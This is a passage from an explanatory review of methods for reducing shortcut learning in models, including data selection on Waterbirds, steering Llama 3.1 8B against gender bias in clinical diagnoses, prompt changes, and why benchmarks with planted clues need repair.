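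The compression itself needs no retraining or group labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many components to keep by looking at the gap, which requires group labels to measure. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from undoing part of the fine-tuning. Keeping randomly chosen components worked less well on CivilComments, so the ranking by size seems to matter.

Fazla and Hashemi choose a small part of the training data and train on it in the ordinary way. To choose it, they first train one network to favour the shortcut, then train a second alongside it using a formula much like the product of experts. They average each item's loss during training as a stand-in for how much a network has to memorise the item. This gives two scores, one for how hard the shortcut makes the item and one for how hard its real content is. They first select items for which the shortcut gives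 the wrong answer, then fill the remaining places using the second score.

On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background usually gives away the type of bird, training on 10% of the data raised accuracy on the worst group from 81.2% to 91.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. Group DRO, with all its group labels, reached 91.4% on the worst group. All four datasets tested consist of images, so it is unclear whether the method works on language.

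### Models that people only prompt

Most of these methods change how a model learns from a task's labelled items, so they don't apply to a model prompted without such training. Spectral compression doesn't apply either, because there is no fine-tuning update to compress. A developer could train a new final layer on a prompted model's internal states, but a test would then measure that layer's predictions instead of the answers the model gives when prompted.

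In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) correct a prompted model while it answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. Gender was irrelevant to all of these diagnoses, but changing one word that gave the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

Their method reads which answer the model's internal state favours at each layer:

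1. If an early layer and the last layer favour the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the output towards that answer.
2. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes the output towards "no".
3. Otherwise, it leaves the output alone.

This fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which is still high. Because the method doesn't detect the shortcut itself, many of the errors it fixed may have had other causes. It also needs access to the model's internal states, which users of most commercial models don't have.

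Changing the prompt needs no such access, but the results are less predictable. Telling Llama to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its errors and turned 2.8% of its correct answers wrong. Because it had far more correct answers than errors, the total number of errors rose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of errors and turned 47.5% of correct answers wrong, though Sakib and colleagues counted a response that chose none of the options as wrong. A short warning worked on the newer models in Wang and Song's test with celebrities' names.

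### Why the test still needs repair

Training a model to ignore clues does not remove them from the test, where they can still affect how models rank. An example is the simplest clue that Clark and colleagues planted, a number that matched the label 80% of the time.

| Training | Number still matches the label 80% of the time | Number is random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 69.4% |
| Product of experts | 81.3% | 76.3% |

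On the in-distribution test in the first column, the ordinary model scores five points higher than the debiased one, but it scores seven points lower once the clue stops working. A developer who wants to lead on the first test therefore has a reason not to debias, and someone comparing published scores usually can't tell which developers have debiased their models. To rank the two models by what they can do without the clue, the benchmark's makers would have to randomise the number in the test items, regardless of how the developers had trained their models.
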